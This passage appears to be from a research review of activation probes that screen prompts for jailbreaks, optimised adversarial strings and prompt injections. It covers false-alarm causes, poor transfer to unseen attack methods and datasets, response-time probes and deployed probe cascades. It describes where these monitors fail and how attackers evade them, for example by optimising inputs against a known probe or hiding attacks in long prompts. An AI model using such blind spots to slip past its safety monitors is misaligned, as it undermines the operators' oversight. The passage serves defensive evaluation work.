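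Encoded data caused most of the false alarms in *SkillGate* (2026), which describes a detector of malicious instruction files for coding agents. The detector wrongly flagged an average of 17 out of 1,500 harmless files (1.13%). About 13 of the 17 contained base64, which encodes data as a long string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Base64 has no words or grammar, so a probe could easily confuse it with an optimised string.

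The evidence on whether language affects false alarms is less clear. The commercial filter in *SITO* wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless Ukrainian texts and 1.3% of harmless English ones, but the margins of error overlap. All the Ukrainian false alarms came from texts that differed only slightly from harmful ones. The rate for Ukrainian translations of English texts was 0.8%, so language was probably not the cause. However, that filter screens for harmful meaning. A probe that behaves like a perplexity filter could do worse, since harmless prompts can have high perplexity if they are multilingual, noisy or long, as Alshaalan and Rodrigues note.

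Typing errors are the easiest case to test. A researcher can add one, three or ten random errors to each natural prompt and measure how much the probe's false-alarm rate rises.

Training on harmless look-alikes can reduce false alarms. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) showed this in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* for prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. They tested probes on six open models. With the usual training data and a cut-off of 0.5, a typical probe flagged 80% of conversations that matched the attacked ones but had no injection, and 98% of harmless notices in the same format as an attack.

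Kale and Vishwanath then added both kinds of harmless example to the training data and used a more strongly regularised classifier. The shares of harmless cases flagged fell to 17% and 11%, and the probe still flagged 96% of attacks that had no special formatting. The same classifier with the usual training data flagged 59% and 95% of the harmless cases, so most of the improvement came from the new examples. However, in applications that were not in the training data, the retrained probe flagged only 58% of the unformatted attacks, compared with 95% for the original probe.

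The equivalent examples for optimised prompts would be readable requests followed by code, base64 or random tokens, each as long as the optimised string. If the probe could no longer detect optimised strings after training on these examples, it had probably been detecting gibberish.

### Unseen attack methods

A company cannot know which attack it will face next, so the most useful tests leave whole attack methods out of the probe's training data. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. They trained probes on activations at the last prompt token, in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, to predict whether each jailbreak would succeed. An automatic grader labelled the outcomes.

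When the training and test sets contained the same attack methods, the probes were more than 80% accurate on three models and at least 70% accurate on the other two. Kirch and colleagues then held out each of the ten most successful methods in turn. Average accuracy on the held-out method was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. For those probes, the features that predicted success in the training attacks must have predicted failure in the new one. Probes consistently transferred better on the Mistral model, which Kirch and colleagues describe as having no safety fine-tuning.

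These probes predict jailbreak success, while Melamed and colleagues propose detecting optimisation. A GCG string is optimised whether or not it succeeds as a jailbreak, so a probe for optimisation could transfer better to a new attack method than a probe for success. It could also transfer worse if the new method produces fluent text. Training on GCG and testing on AutoDAN or FLRT, then swapping the methods, would test this.

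The average over attack types can hide serious failures. The table shows results for three of the Gemini probes, as percentages. The probes were not trained on any of the known jailbreaks, which include harmful requests with GCG suffixes and attacks that use other methods.

| Probe | Plain attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
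|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7 | 70.5 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 13.6 |
| Non-linear, highest ten-token window | 8.6 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

Averaging over all tokens works reasonably well on plain attacks but fails on the other two types, probably because harmless or meaningless tokens dilute the signal. Taking the highest moving average fixes this but gives many more false alarms on long prompts, which offer more chances for a high score. The third probe, selected for further tests, avoids both problems. It uses a small neural network and gives some tokens more weight than others, so it is not a simple linear probe. A company that wants to detect short optimised strings in long documents may need a similar probe.

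Attackers can also defeat a known probe by optimising inputs against it, as Jahed and Alouani found in *Bypassing Prompt Injection Detectors through Evasive Injections* (2026).

### Unseen datasets and new models

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much better a probe does on prompts from datasets used in its training than on prompts from new datasets. Fomin combined 18 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and harmless prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.996 when every dataset contributed to both training and testing, and 0.912 when Fomin held out one dataset at a time. The drop on the four main models ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. These results and the failures on new datasets in *False Sense of Security* show that a random train-test split is a poor test of a screening probe.

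Part of the cause was that 11 of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could classify their prompts correctly just by detecting which dataset they came from. But Fomin found substantial gaps on mixed datasets too. Pairing gives evil twins some protection from this problem, but a screen trained on a mixture of jailbreak collections and ordinary conversations would not have that protection.

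No layer or token position was best on every dataset. On HarmBench, Fomin's probe was 65% accurate at the last token of the chat formatting and 43% accurate at the last token of the user's message. On another dataset, llmail, the accuracies were 29% and 71%, respectively. A company that picks the layer and position using a single type of attack could easily make a bad choice for other types.

Probes also need to be retested whenever the model changes, because their weights apply to one set of activations. If a company trains a new model from scratch, the old weights are meaningless, since activation number 200 will represent something else. Fine-tuning changes the activations less, but it can still shift the scores and therefore the false-alarm rate. Retraining the probe does not guarantee similar results. Alotaibi and Ahmed trained a separate middle-layer probe for each of two models, and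 the probes blocked 22% of suffix prompts on one and 93% on the other.

### Probes that read the response

The probes described so far classify a prompt once the model has read it. A response-time probe also uses activations from while the model writes its answer. The company has to let the model start answering, but the probe can then use evidence of what the model is doing, which may be clearer than what the prompt appears to ask for.

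*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) should not count as evidence for response-time probes, because Mitra added a notice in November 2026 that errors in the evaluation code meant its empirical results were not supported. In June, the paper had reported that a linear probe on the first five tokens of the answer had an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00 on seven models with 7 to 31 billion parameters. The main target was prefilling, an attack that supplies the opening words of the model's own answer.

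Mitra maintains that the paper's theoretical argument still holds. According to that argument, a defence that acts only when activations at one layer look unlike those of harmless prompts cannot catch an attack whose activations look harmless at that layer. This is nearly true by definition, and we cannot tell from it how often such attacks occur.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) provide better evidence in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They trained a linear probe on activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe scores each token, and a moving average smooths the scores so that one odd token cannot trigger a flag. Training puts most weight on the tokens with the highest harm scores, so the probe can treat the innocent start of a conversation as harmless even if the conversation becomes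 harmful later.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to jailbreak a model. They set the threshold so that the probe would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, close to the rate for a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Probes that used fewer layers did worse. The probe also flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did.

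Probes that read activations during the response are better suited to detecting harm than to detecting optimisation. An evil twin is built to produce the same answers as a natural prompt, so the text near the model's current position becomes more similar for the two prompts as the answer grows. The model can still attend to the odd tokens in the prompt, and some trace of them may remain in its activations, but the difference is likely to be clearest before the answer begins.

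### Probes in service

The Gemini paper reports that its findings helped Google DeepMind deploy probes against cyberattack misuse in public versions of Gemini. According to Kale and Vishwanath, Anthropic runs probes for prompt injection on material its agents retrieve in many products. These systems look for harmful requests or injected instructions, so a probe for optimised prompts would be an addition to them.

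In the published designs, a probe checks everything first, and a slower language model reviews only what the probe passes on. In tests on Gemini, a probe combined with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. The probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters.

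Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025, recording its decisions without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. The system would therefore have allowed more than 99% of the exchanges that the probe flagged. A probe that flags 5.5% of traffic would be unusable if it blocked prompts by itself, but it works well as a first check. The trial does not show how many of the refusals would have been correct.

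A second check would also help with the base-rate problem for optimised prompts. In the earlier example, the probe flagged 10,094 of a million prompts, 95 of them correctly. If a second detector had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the probe's, it would confirm about 90 of the correct flags and 100 of the false ones. Nearly half of the remaining flags would then be correct, instead of fewer than 1%.

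In practice, the mistakes are likely to be related. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran seven safeguards separately on 100 harmless prompts, and at least one safeguard led to a refusal for 60 of them. If the refusals had been unrelated, 81 would have been expected. Part of the overlap arose because the model refused eight of the prompts even without a safeguard. If the probe had mainly learned to detect improbable text, a perplexity filter would be a poor second check for optimised prompts, because both would flag the same harmless base64 and code. A language model asked whether the strange part of a prompt has an ordinary purpose would be more likely to correct the probe's mistakes.
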